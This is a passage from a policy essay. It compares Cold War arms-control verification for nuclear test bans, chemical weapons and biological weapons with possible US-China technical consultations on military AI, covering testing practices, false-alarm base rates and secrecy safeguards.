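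Soviet officials asked why a government that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it. But when scientists from both sides examined the cavity theory late in 1959, the Soviet team conceded that it was theoretically valid, though not that anyone could make it work. The scientists agreed on little else, and their report had separate American, British and Soviet annexes.

Most of the pessimistic numbers turned out to be wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes would occur each year in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true figure was about zero. The conversion from seismic magnitude to explosive yield was also faulty. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, using roughly this relation between the magnitude *m* and the yield *Y* in kilotons:

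m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

For a magnitude of 4.75, this gives about 19 kilotons. Later measurements in Nevada gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which puts the same magnitude at about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site the relation was m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so the limit there would have been only 2.5 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 threshold in March 1960, before it had carried out any underground nuclear tests. Neither side knew that the same magnitude limit would have restricted Soviet explosions to about a quarter of the yield of American ones.

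The talks failed for political as well as technical reasons. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records senior American officials discussing how the negotiations might end. One view was that the United States would look better in public if the talks broke down over controls than over the link to wider disarmament. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told the same meeting that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old. He may well have been right, but the unfavorable data were also politically useful to some of the officials present.

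In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but still allowed underground tests. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. The dispute did lead to funding for better science. American funding for seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, and a government panel recommended raising it to about $18 million, with more for test explosions. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

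The experts of 1958 had to estimate from one explosion how well a global network would perform. Their governments also wanted to know whether that would be good enough. Seismologists cannot answer that, because it depends on how much harm an undetected test would do and how much risk a government will accept.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

The next attempt gave the scientists a narrower task and much more time. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces it to 1973, when experts met for a single session at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such occasional meetings would never produce anything, and they wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate.

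The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976 and asked it to specify a monitoring system's seismic network, data links and processing centres. The mandate excluded the question of whether the system would be good enough to verify a treaty, which spared the group the argument that had spoiled the earlier talks. The group's members came from both blocs and from non-aligned states such as India and Egypt, and Chinese experts were attending by 1986.

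The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, giving its arrival time, strength and frequency. Level II was the full recording, which a centre would request only for events of special interest. In the late 1970s, analysts read the paper records by eye and sent their summaries by telex.

Three international trials tested the design:

| Trial | What participants exchanged | What was new |
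|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I summaries | Regular use of the world weather organisation's telecommunications network |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings | Fast links, with data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995 to 2000 | Continuous data from primary stations (58 planned), and data on request from auxiliary stations (93 planned) | A prototype of one central international data centre |

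These trials mainly used data from natural earthquakes, so participants could practise every day without embarrassing any government or revealing secrets. They could also find practical problems that no working paper would have revealed, for example in sending their data over a telecommunications system built for weather reports.

For much of the 1980s there was no treaty negotiation for the group to serve, but it kept meeting, and its members also stayed in contact at informal receptions. Its work was therefore ready to use when political conditions changed. The third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal 1996), while diplomats were still negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so they could watch a working version of the system they were writing into the text.

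The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three. Its seismic network has 170 stations (50 primary and 120 auxiliary), which happens to match the upper figure in Penney's plan. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's technical staff collect and analyse the data but leave it to the member states to judge whether anyone has cheated.

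Console and the three Norwegians all worked on the system and are proud of it, but its detection of the North Korean tests is solid evidence that it works. Seismologists could remove a technical objection to a ban but could not make governments want one, and the treaty is still not in force. It must be ratified by 44 named countries, several of which have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

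### The Joint Verification Experiment

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty remained unratified for sixteen years, and during the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the accusations came from a faulty correction for differences in rock. The hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet sites. An 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 had already revealed the problem, because the formula used for Nevada put it at 300 kilotons. In 1977 an official US panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the amount that the seismic data suggested, so legal Soviet tests near the limit still looked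 too big.

American officials also misrepresented the uncertainty. Seismic estimates were supposed to be accurate within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, but the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would register at 150 or below was less than one in 40. A country that cheated would also run an equal risk that the error would make its explosion look bigger.

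Combining measurements would have reduced the error. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor *F* is:

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining two methods of estimating yield, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. This reduces only random error, so scientists would still have needed Soviet explosions of known yield to correct for the effect of the rock at the test site.

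The Reagan administration preferred to measure the power of nuclear tests with CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. For a bomb of about 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre changes the result by about 50 kilotons. Moscow favoured seismic readings. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the two governments ended the deadlock in December 1987 by agreeing to try both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons.

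The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union did the same at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each team brought its own equipment to both sites. Secrecy was a practical problem because a cable close to a bomb can pick up electrical signals that reveal details of its design. The National Archives' list of records from the experiment includes an evaluation of an anti-intrusion device.

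Van der Vink and Paine, citing press reports, write that CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the legal limit. Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the United States had broken the treaty according to its own preferred method. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated margin of about 30%, so they proved no violation. For the Semipalatinsk test, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, combined two kinds of seismic measurement and calculated a yield of 113 kilotons. The US government refused to release the official yield, which made it hard for outside scientists to check how well the methods agreed.

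The White House already favoured one of the methods being compared. On the day of the Nevada test, it said it hoped the test would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX needs a hole beside an announced explosion, so it cannot detect a secret one and was useless for policing a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete ban liked it for this reason. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that campaigned for a ban and had set up private seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986. But he and van der Vink quote a former Pentagon official who said much the same in print.

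The experiment succeeded within its limits. The two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The experiment also began two decades of cooperation between the weapons laboratories. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered personal contact with American physicists its main result. That cooperation also depended on politics. American and Russian officials celebrated the 25th anniversary together in Nevada in 2013, but the center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* describes official silence on both sides five years later.

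### Chemical weapons: rehearsals in working factories

Chemical weapons posed a problem that nuclear bombs did not, because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol to make inks and dyes, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Because a ban could not simply outlaw such chemicals, negotiators in Geneva in the 1980s had to find out whether an inspector could tell legal from illegal production in a working factory, and whether the factory's owner could tolerate the visit.

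A few countries experimented with trial inspections early on, and from 1988 many more held them at their own chemical plants. They used the draft chemical weapons treaty as a guide and reported the results in Geneva. Inspectors compared the raw materials a plant had bought with the products it had sold, walked along the pipes, and took samples. They found that the accounts never balance exactly, because some material always ends up as waste. Plants that switch from one product to another were the hardest to check. Negotiators could use these findings to decide how long an inspection should last, which records inspectors should see, and how much of a chemical a plant could handle before it had to declare it.

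Britain also held practice inspections at its own military sites, including sensitive ones. These helped develop "managed access", under which the host must address the inspectors' concern but may protect unrelated secrets. Staff can cover equipment, clear away papers and log off computers. They can also restrict sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals, so that the inspectors do not learn what else the sample contains.

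In September 1989, Australia brought governments and chemical companies from more than 60 countries together in Canberra. Industry representatives declared their opposition to chemical weapons and their willingness to work with governments on a treaty. The conference did not negotiate the treaty text, but it brought companies into talks that had previously been about them. They could now explain which inspection rules would shut down a production line and suggest alternatives.

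The companies had several reasons to accept inspection. They earned almost nothing from nerve gas, so a ban would cost them little. But being linked to chemical weapons was a serious risk to their reputation. Western firms had sold ingredients and equipment to Iraq, which used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and in early 1989 the press exposed a West German company's role in building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya. Without a treaty, companies also faced a growing number of national export controls. The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members later gave them another reason to support it. During the American ratification debate in 1997, the industry's association warned that staying out could put about $600 million a year in exports at risk.

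The Soviet Union and the United States, which had the largest chemical weapons stockpiles, also ran a separate bilateral track. In October 1987 the Soviet Union showed foreign diplomats its chemical munitions at Shikhany, and the following month the United States hosted Soviet visitors at its depot in Tooele, Utah. In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, the two foreign ministers signed a memorandum on exchanging data about their stockpiles and visiting each other's sites. The first exchange took place that December. Each side could then compare the other's figures with its own intelligence before either had to accept a multilateral treaty.

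The exchange had a serious gap, because comparing declared stocks with sites the owner has chosen to show cannot uncover a programme the owner has left out. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed that it had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichoks.

Governments completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it entered into force in 1997 with its own inspectorate. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Inspection has not prevented every violation, since Syria used chemical weapons even after joining the convention, but it has still achieved far more than any effort on biological weapons.

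### Biological weapons: 21 measures and no protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. In 1991 its members asked a group of governmental experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, held four sessions in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth.

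VEREX examined 21 measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, requiring declarations and using satellites. Others required visiting a site to interview staff, look at equipment, audit records, take samples or install monitors. The experts asked how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets.

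The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but some combinations could be useful. For example, a declaration that a site has a large fermenter is more informative if visitors can check whether the staff, safety equipment and stated product are consistent with each other. The experts agreed that the measures could increase confidence to varying degrees by making activities more transparent, but did not claim that any combination would reliably detect cheating.

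The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than a list of microbes, so an inspector has to judge the purpose of the work. A laboratory may legally keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, for example. A nuclear test shakes the ground and nerve agent production involves tons of material, but a few cells of a dangerous microbe can grow into a large stock in a fermenter within days. Staff can then clean the fermenter and go back to making something else.

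Members nevertheless began to negotiate a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 Tóth, who chaired these talks too, had a draft of about 200 pages with declarations, visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said it would not deter cheating and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and members suspended their review conference for a year.

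The American argument had some force, because a microbe bred for production can be a pharmaceutical company's most valuable asset, and a thief needs only a trace of it to grow more. A chemical sample may reveal what a factory makes, but it cannot reproduce itself. But Britain and several other countries held practice visits at biological sites and found ways to protect such secrets. The American companies mostly remained opposed, and no meeting like the one in Canberra changed their minds. Other governments also disliked parts of the draft, especially on export controls, and some may have been content to let the United States take the blame.

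A separate series of visits had already shown how such inspections could go wrong. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain and described a huge secret biological weapons programme. British and American experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. They saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, starting with non-military ones.

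The visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Because the arrangement was reciprocal, Russian experts also went to plants in the United States owned by the drug company Pfizer. One plant, in Indiana, was on a site where the US Army had prepared to produce biological weapons during the Second World War. Pfizer had to answer suspicions about an army programme from half a century earlier, and other companies noticed. The three governments never agreed on visits to military sites, so Russia's military biological laboratories, which worried the American and British governments most, stayed closed. The process died out later in the decade.

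The visitors in 1991 saw a great deal but could not determine whether the Soviet biological programme was meant for attack or defence. Either kind of programme could use an aerosol chamber, so better instruments would not have answered the question. Progress came from Pasechnik's information and Yeltsin's admission.

### Five conditions, compared with military AI

Five conditions help to explain these results: a narrow question, something to measure, a political mandate, industry's cooperation and protection for secrets.

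| Case | Narrow question | Something to measure | Political mandate | Industry's cooperation | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts | Partly; governments also wanted to know whether controls were good enough | Yes, but data from only one underground test | Yes, but the two sides understood it differently | Not needed | Disputed; Moscow feared spying |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Yes | Yes, seismic waves | Yes, for twenty years | Not needed | Easy, with earthquake data |
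| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes, the yield of two explosions | Yes | Yes, from both leaders | Weapons laboratories took part | Special equipment and unpublished results |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, mostly about listed chemicals | Yes, molecules and tonnages | Yes | Yes | Managed access |
| Biological weapons | No, the purpose of the work | Rarely | Yes, until 2001 | Weak in the United States | Disputed to the end |
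| Military AI | Available, but not yet chosen | For some tasks | Only for general talks | Untested | Mostly unsolved |

Having a narrow question is the easiest condition for talks on military AI to meet, because governments only have to choose one. Asking whether a system is safe resembles the question that biologists could not answer, since the answer depends on purpose and circumstances. A question about how often a certain kind of software mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat at night is closer to asking for the yield of an explosion.

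Engineers can measure the answer to a question like that. They can count wrong labels in an agreed set of pictures, or how often a model escalates in a simulated crisis, as Payne did in his wargames. But results from one setting may not hold in another. American analysts had a formula that worked for nuclear tests in Nevada but gave wrong answers when they applied it elsewhere. An error rate measured on one coast, in clear weather and against vessels that aren't trying to hide, may be just as misleading on another. Other questions, such as whether an officer relies too much on a recommendation, require tests of people as well as software.

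The political mandate is incomplete. The SI Dialogue gives American and Chinese officials a reason to meet, but neither government has publicly asked a technical group to study a military question. An expert group working from Bessent's spoken account of the Shenzhen understanding might repeat the confusion of 1958, when one delegation expected to carry out an agreement and the other expected to find out whether one was possible.

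Industry may be the hardest condition to judge. Like the chemical companies, AI companies have reputations to protect and an interest in facing one set of rules instead of many. But their military products are often versions of their civilian ones, and armed forces are paying customers. Chemical companies could promise not to make nerve gas and lose almost nothing, whereas an AI company that submits its best model to foreign scrutiny would expose the basis of its whole business. Nobody will know what the companies would accept until somebody runs a trial.

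Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to technical consultations on military AI. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. In this respect, it is more like a drug company's microbe than a chemical sample. The methods that worked in chemical plants are also hard to apply to AI. Managed access lets a host log off its computers during an inspection, but someone inspecting military AI would need to see what is on them. Owners could run agreed tests on their own machines and share only the results, but the other side would have to trust that they had tested the system they actually use.

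### The objection that software is different

A sceptic could object that this history does not apply to military AI, and the objection is correct for any agreement that tries to limit what military software can do. A nuclear test shakes the ground and a chemical plant needs pipes and trucks, but software has no comparable physical signs, and its owner can change it as soon as the inspectors leave. The nearest precedent for such an agreement is the ban on biological weapons, and the attempt to verify that ban failed even though fermenters are harder to hide than files.

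Dual use is a weaker part of the objection. Nearly everything in a chemical plant has a civilian purpose, but inspectors could still do their work because the treaty named particular chemicals and quantities. Naming a particular use of AI, such as identifying ships, could similarly narrow the subject, but the software would still not be visible from outside.

The objection also leaves out that much technical consultation had purposes other than detecting violations. The 1988 experiment let two governments that distrusted each other compare ways of measuring the same event. The Group of Scientific Experts agreed on what a station should record and in what format to send it. Engineers from rival countries could similarly work out how to describe a failure or report an error rate without anyone inspecting a weapon. Software makes this easier in one respect, because engineers can run the same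 program on the same thousand images as often as they like, whereas a nuclear test happens only once, and both teams can check the calculations.

The difference in pace is harder to overcome. The Group of Scientific Experts had twenty years to work with improving instruments on a subject, the Earth, that did not change. Developers replace leading AI models within months, so a joint study of one model may be out of date before the delegations have approved its wording. Experts would do better to agree on a testing method they can apply to the next model than on a finding about the current one. They should also let their governments decide what error rate is acceptable. In 1958 governments did not separate that decision from the measurements, and underground testing continued for decades after seismologists had learned to detect it.

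## Organising technical consultations on military AI

Engineers from rival armed forces can compare how they test software only if doing so does not help either side build better weapons or defeat the other's existing ones. Bessent's plan to compare how the two countries test advanced models before release gives these engineers an official opportunity to talk, although military testers have more to keep secret than civilian ones.

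Participants can reveal how capable their own side's systems are without disclosing a secret. As IAPS points out, if an engineer mentions that her company has begun checking its model for a dangerous skill, her listeners may conclude that the model has acquired it.

Experts disagree about how easily AI safety can be separated from capability. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, treats safety and performance as separate lines of research, so rivals could share the first and keep the second to themselves. IAPS is more doubtful, because techniques that make a model easier to steer also make it more useful. That doubt is justified for weapons, since software that mistakes fewer fishing boats for warships will cause fewer accidental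 clashes but is also a better weapon. A government that shares a remedy has to judge whether preventing those accidents is worth improving its rival's forces.

### What each subject reveals

| Subject | Example | What a rival could learn | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and incident categories | Whether a missed threat and a false alarm count as the same kind of failure | Very little | Discuss openly and publish |
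| Test and evaluation practice | When a unit must retest software after an update | How careful the other side is, and where it cuts corners | Start from published guidance |
| Methods for finding failures | How to detect that a camera image is unlike anything in the training data | Techniques that also work against the other side's systems | Demonstrate on a public or purpose-built model |
| Known weaknesses | Weather in which a recognition system fails | How to fool the system | Discuss only faults that are common to the technology and already public |
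| Test results | The share of hostile vessels that a system in service misses | How many attackers would get through | Keep at home, but compare how each side calculates them |
| Model details | Training data, design, the trained model itself | How to copy the system or find its faults | Exclude |

Consultations can sensibly start with the subjects at the top of the table. According to DefenseScoop, experts in the US-China series that met in Thailand were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons around 2020, then moved on to testing.

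Methods for finding failures are the hardest subject to classify as safe or unsafe to share. IAPS considers it safer to share tests of whether a model can evade human oversight than tests of its offensive skills. Testers often have to adjust a model to bring out a dangerous skill before they can measure it, so explaining the test also explains how to get the skill. Applied to military AI, this distinction would let engineers discuss how to test whether a drone obeys an order to return, but not how to test whether it can find a submarine.

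The Pentagon has cleared for public release the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. American testers could present it without revealing anything new, and Chinese testers could bring any comparable guidance their authorities have published. Each side could then ask the other why it requires a particular test.

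### The 22 practices of December 2024

The most detailed unofficial text on the subject is the set of model testing practices that probably came out of the Thailand series. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed it in December 2024, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a summary, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Earlier meetings had also included Russian participants. The group wanted to find out whether such varied delegations could agree on how to test weapons and related military systems that rely heavily on AI, and it agreed on 22 practices.

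Most of the practices concern the life of a system from design to retirement. Armed forces should test the whole system as well as its parts, under conditions as close as possible to those they expect in operations, and test again before moving it to a different environment. A fuller version of the text, *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), gives some of the reasons. Data on an adversary's forces may be scarce because the adversary hides them, so testers may have to add artificial data. A system that keeps learning after deployment can drift into an untested state. Testers also have to find out whether people can supervise the system under operational conditions.

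The practices would make a good agenda for official talks, because each can be put to both sides as a question, such as who decides whether a new environment is different enough to require another test. They are less useful as a standard, because the text says that errors by generative AI in critical military systems must stay within "negligible limits", which testers must specify, but doesn't suggest a figure or a way to choose one.

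The group was more specific about openness, recommending that states publish, where national security allows, their documentation standards, their criteria for how rigorous a test must be and how serious an accident is, and their procedures for legal review. These are all rules about testing, and the list does not include test results or model details, so the Chinese and American experts set about the same limits on disclosure as the table above.

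### What Chinese and American documents have in common

Another way to choose topics is to look for concerns that both countries have already put in writing. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or type of regulation they discussed. The team then rated agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

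| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor reliability; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, academics and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; bias; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarking |
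| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure of information; risk assessments; liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

The results are encouraging for talks on testing. Both countries describe reliability in similar terms, as a system's ability to do what it is supposed to do without failing. Both also want developers to test models before release and to let testers attack them to find faults. But they tested for different things. American documents stressed dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while the nearest Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", next to gambling and pornography. Two delegations could agree that evaluation matters and then find that they had prepared to discuss different risks.

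Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss capabilities relevant to national security, while standards bodies address only the safety of commercial products. Military testing would therefore belong in the official talks or in a separate group of specialists.

The study has several limits as a guide to military consultations. It covers civilian policy and company practice, and readers can infer little from a rule for chatbots about how a navy tests a targeting aid. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded. Two members of the team rated each topic separately and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they agreed. The team also points out that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Reliability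 is a good opening topic partly because almost everyone wants systems to be reliable.

The experts in the China-Europe series also put reliability first. According to Tsinghua CISS's summary of their talks, a better understanding of each other's technical approaches could prevent misperceptions. One scenario in the series, in which software misidentifies a civilian vessel, is also suited to a calculation.

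### Why a 99% system can be wrong ten times out of eleven

Suppose a navy's software flags 99% of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and is used in waters where one vessel in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 vessels, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

The general formula uses three numbers: the share of hostile vessels that the system flags (*s*), the share of harmless vessels that it flags (*f*), and the share of all vessels that are hostile (*p*, the base rate).

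share of alarms that are correct = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The same software gives very different results in different waters:

| Hostile vessels | Correct alarms per 100,000 vessels | False alarms per 100,000 vessels | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |

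In every row, the software classifies 99% of vessels correctly. Where one vessel in 1,000 is hostile, a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly, even though it would miss every hostile vessel.

A delegation could therefore report a true figure and still mislead the other side. If its engineers tested the software on equal numbers of hostile and harmless vessels, 99% of the alarms in the test would be correct, but the captain of a ship on peacetime patrol would see about ten false alarms for every real one. Comparing accuracy figures can also make the worse system look better. A system that flags only 95% of hostile vessels, but just one harmless vessel in 1,000, would be right in nearly half its alarms in the same waters.

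The values of *s* and *f* depend on the test conditions. If darkness and wooden hulls raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, only about 2% of alarms are correct. The size of the test also limits how precisely engineers can estimate *f*. If they try the software on 1,000 harmless vessels and get ten false alarms, they will report a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The share of correct alarms at sea would then be between roughly 5% and 17%.

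Neither navy has to disclose its real figures to learn from this. An attacker could use the share of hostile vessels that a system misses to estimate how many boats might get through, and the false alarm rate to estimate how many decoys would overwhelm a crew. But engineers from both sides could agree on a form listing what must accompany any such figure: the assumed base rate, the number and type of vessels in the test, the weather and light, whether anyone tried to deceive the sensors, and what the crew did with the alarm. They could complete the form together for an invented system, and each navy could then complete it privately for a real one.

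Testers also have to explain their results to the person who uses the system. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer et al., 2024) reports that a panel at the Seoul REAIM summit considered this essential to informed decisions about risk. For example, a captain learns more from hearing that one alarm in eleven is real than from hearing that the system is 99% accurate.

False alarms are a much bigger problem in nuclear warning, because real attacks are so rare that practically every alarm will be false. CNAS (2026) proposed in May that the United States and China move their discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Those experts could begin by calculating the share of alarms that would be false, using invented numbers.

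### Who should attend

Private companies often know the most about the AI models inside governments' weapons. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says that no state has a monopoly on AI and that talks labelled "intergovernmental" generally leave companies out. The Tsinghua summary says that corporate leadership in AI may weaken states' control over important technology, and calls for a clearer division of responsibilities between governments and companies.

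In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies, joined by officials senior enough to give the talks political weight. They argue that the 2024 Geneva meeting went wrong because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The contrast was probably less sharp, since China's own list of its delegation included officials responsible for science and industry. Still, both governments should exchange delegates' names and job descriptions before anyone travels.

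Government testers should lead a consultation on military AI, because they know how armed forces use the software and can report the results back to them. Each delegation also needs an officer who has operated a comparable system, since testing has to cover the crew. Company engineers are most useful in sessions on testing methods. They can help prepare the government's papers but attend only those sessions, which keeps them out of discussions of military operations. When one company's product is at issue, an engineer from a university or standards body may be a better choice, because they have no stake in its sales.

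Companies also hold much of the information about AI failures. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. He also expected an incident channel to need dedicated technical staff. The same staff could keep a technical consultation going between meetings, when company engineers are back at their jobs.

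### Export controls and secrecy laws

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls off the agenda so that talks on risk do not become bargaining over chips. But the controls still limit what participants can say. Under American rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even in conversation, and the government's standing policy is to refuse licences for sharing military technology with China. Information that is already public is generally exempt, which is a strong practical reason to build meetings around published documents. China has its own controls on exporting technical data, and its broad state secrets law leaves its experts unsure of what they may say.

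Rules can also change between the invitation and the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. An engineer who had planned to demonstrate a testing method on Fable 5 to Chinese colleagues while its controls were in force would have had to cancel. An older model that anyone can download is a safer choice, even if it is less impressive.

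Besides clearing its papers at home, each delegation should bring a lawyer who can stop a discussion, because participants who have to guess at the legal limits tend to say nothing.

### Keeping the meeting from becoming intelligence collection

Organisers cannot stop participants from reporting what they hear, so they have to limit what participants are able to reveal. One protection is to exclude people who know the current weaknesses of systems in service. Someone who has tested civilian ship-recognition software can discuss false alarms competently without knowing what a particular frigate's systems fail to detect. Such an expert will have less authority with the other side's navy, but will know fewer secrets that could be disclosed by accident.

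If both delegations answer the same written questions, submitted weeks ahead, neither can steer the conversation towards what its intelligence service wants to know. Participants should be able to decline any question without giving a reason, and they should decline some that they could safely answer so that a refusal is not informative. A fixed agenda also helps, because a sudden request to discuss attacks on satellite links might suggest that one side has found a way to carry them out.

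Demonstrations should run on the host's computers with public data, and nobody should plug in a visitor's drive. After the meeting, each delegation should discuss what it revealed and what it thinks it learned. IAPS also suggests debriefings because participants may come home with an exaggerated idea of the rival's abilities. A boast about a secret project is hard to check in a live discussion and could feed an arms race.

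These precautions make a meeting duller and slower, and too many of them would make it not worth attending. They are easiest to accept when the subject is a testing method. If a delegation keeps asking for results from systems in service, the host should end the session.

### Promises about software that nobody can verify

If a government promised that its drones would never fire without a human order, no other government could currently confirm it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this problem with a Cold War treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would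 generally accept as conclusive.

Even full access to the software would not solve this. Testers can try only a sample of the situations a drone might meet, and a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation they did not try. Its behaviour also depends on settings, sensors and the orders its operators receive. A digital fingerprint could prove that two copies of the software are identical, but not that every drone in the fleet carries that software. The country that owns the drones can control which version it installs, but it too cannot be certain how the model will act in an untested situation.

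Consultation can still make a promise that drones will not fire without a human order more informative. Engineers can ask what would count as a human order, which part of the system is supposed to block a shot without one, and how the owner tests that part when the radio link fails. A government that has no answers has probably not done the engineering needed to keep the promise. Good answers do not prove compliance, but they give the other side specific claims to compare with what the drones later do. If both sides also improve their own tests as a result, accidents should become less likely, even if neither side believes the other.

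Technical consultation can also help governments prepare to explain an accident. The 2024 practices propose standards for investigating serious incidents that involve military AI. These would cover which incidents require an investigation, whether it takes place inside or outside the country, how investigators handle secret information, how the system's owner fixes the fault, and how much the owner tells others. Two governments could agree on most of this without showing each other any software. If a drone later killed someone by mistake, the victim's government could at least ask whether the owner had followed the procedure it had described.

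## Agreeing rules of behaviour between armed forces

Armed forces can agree in advance how their ships, aircraft and vehicles will behave when they meet, so that fewer encounters end in a collision or a shot. Such rules suit military AI in one respect, because they concern conduct that the other side can see. A ship's captain can tell whether an approaching drone keeps its distance, even though she cannot inspect its software.

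### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

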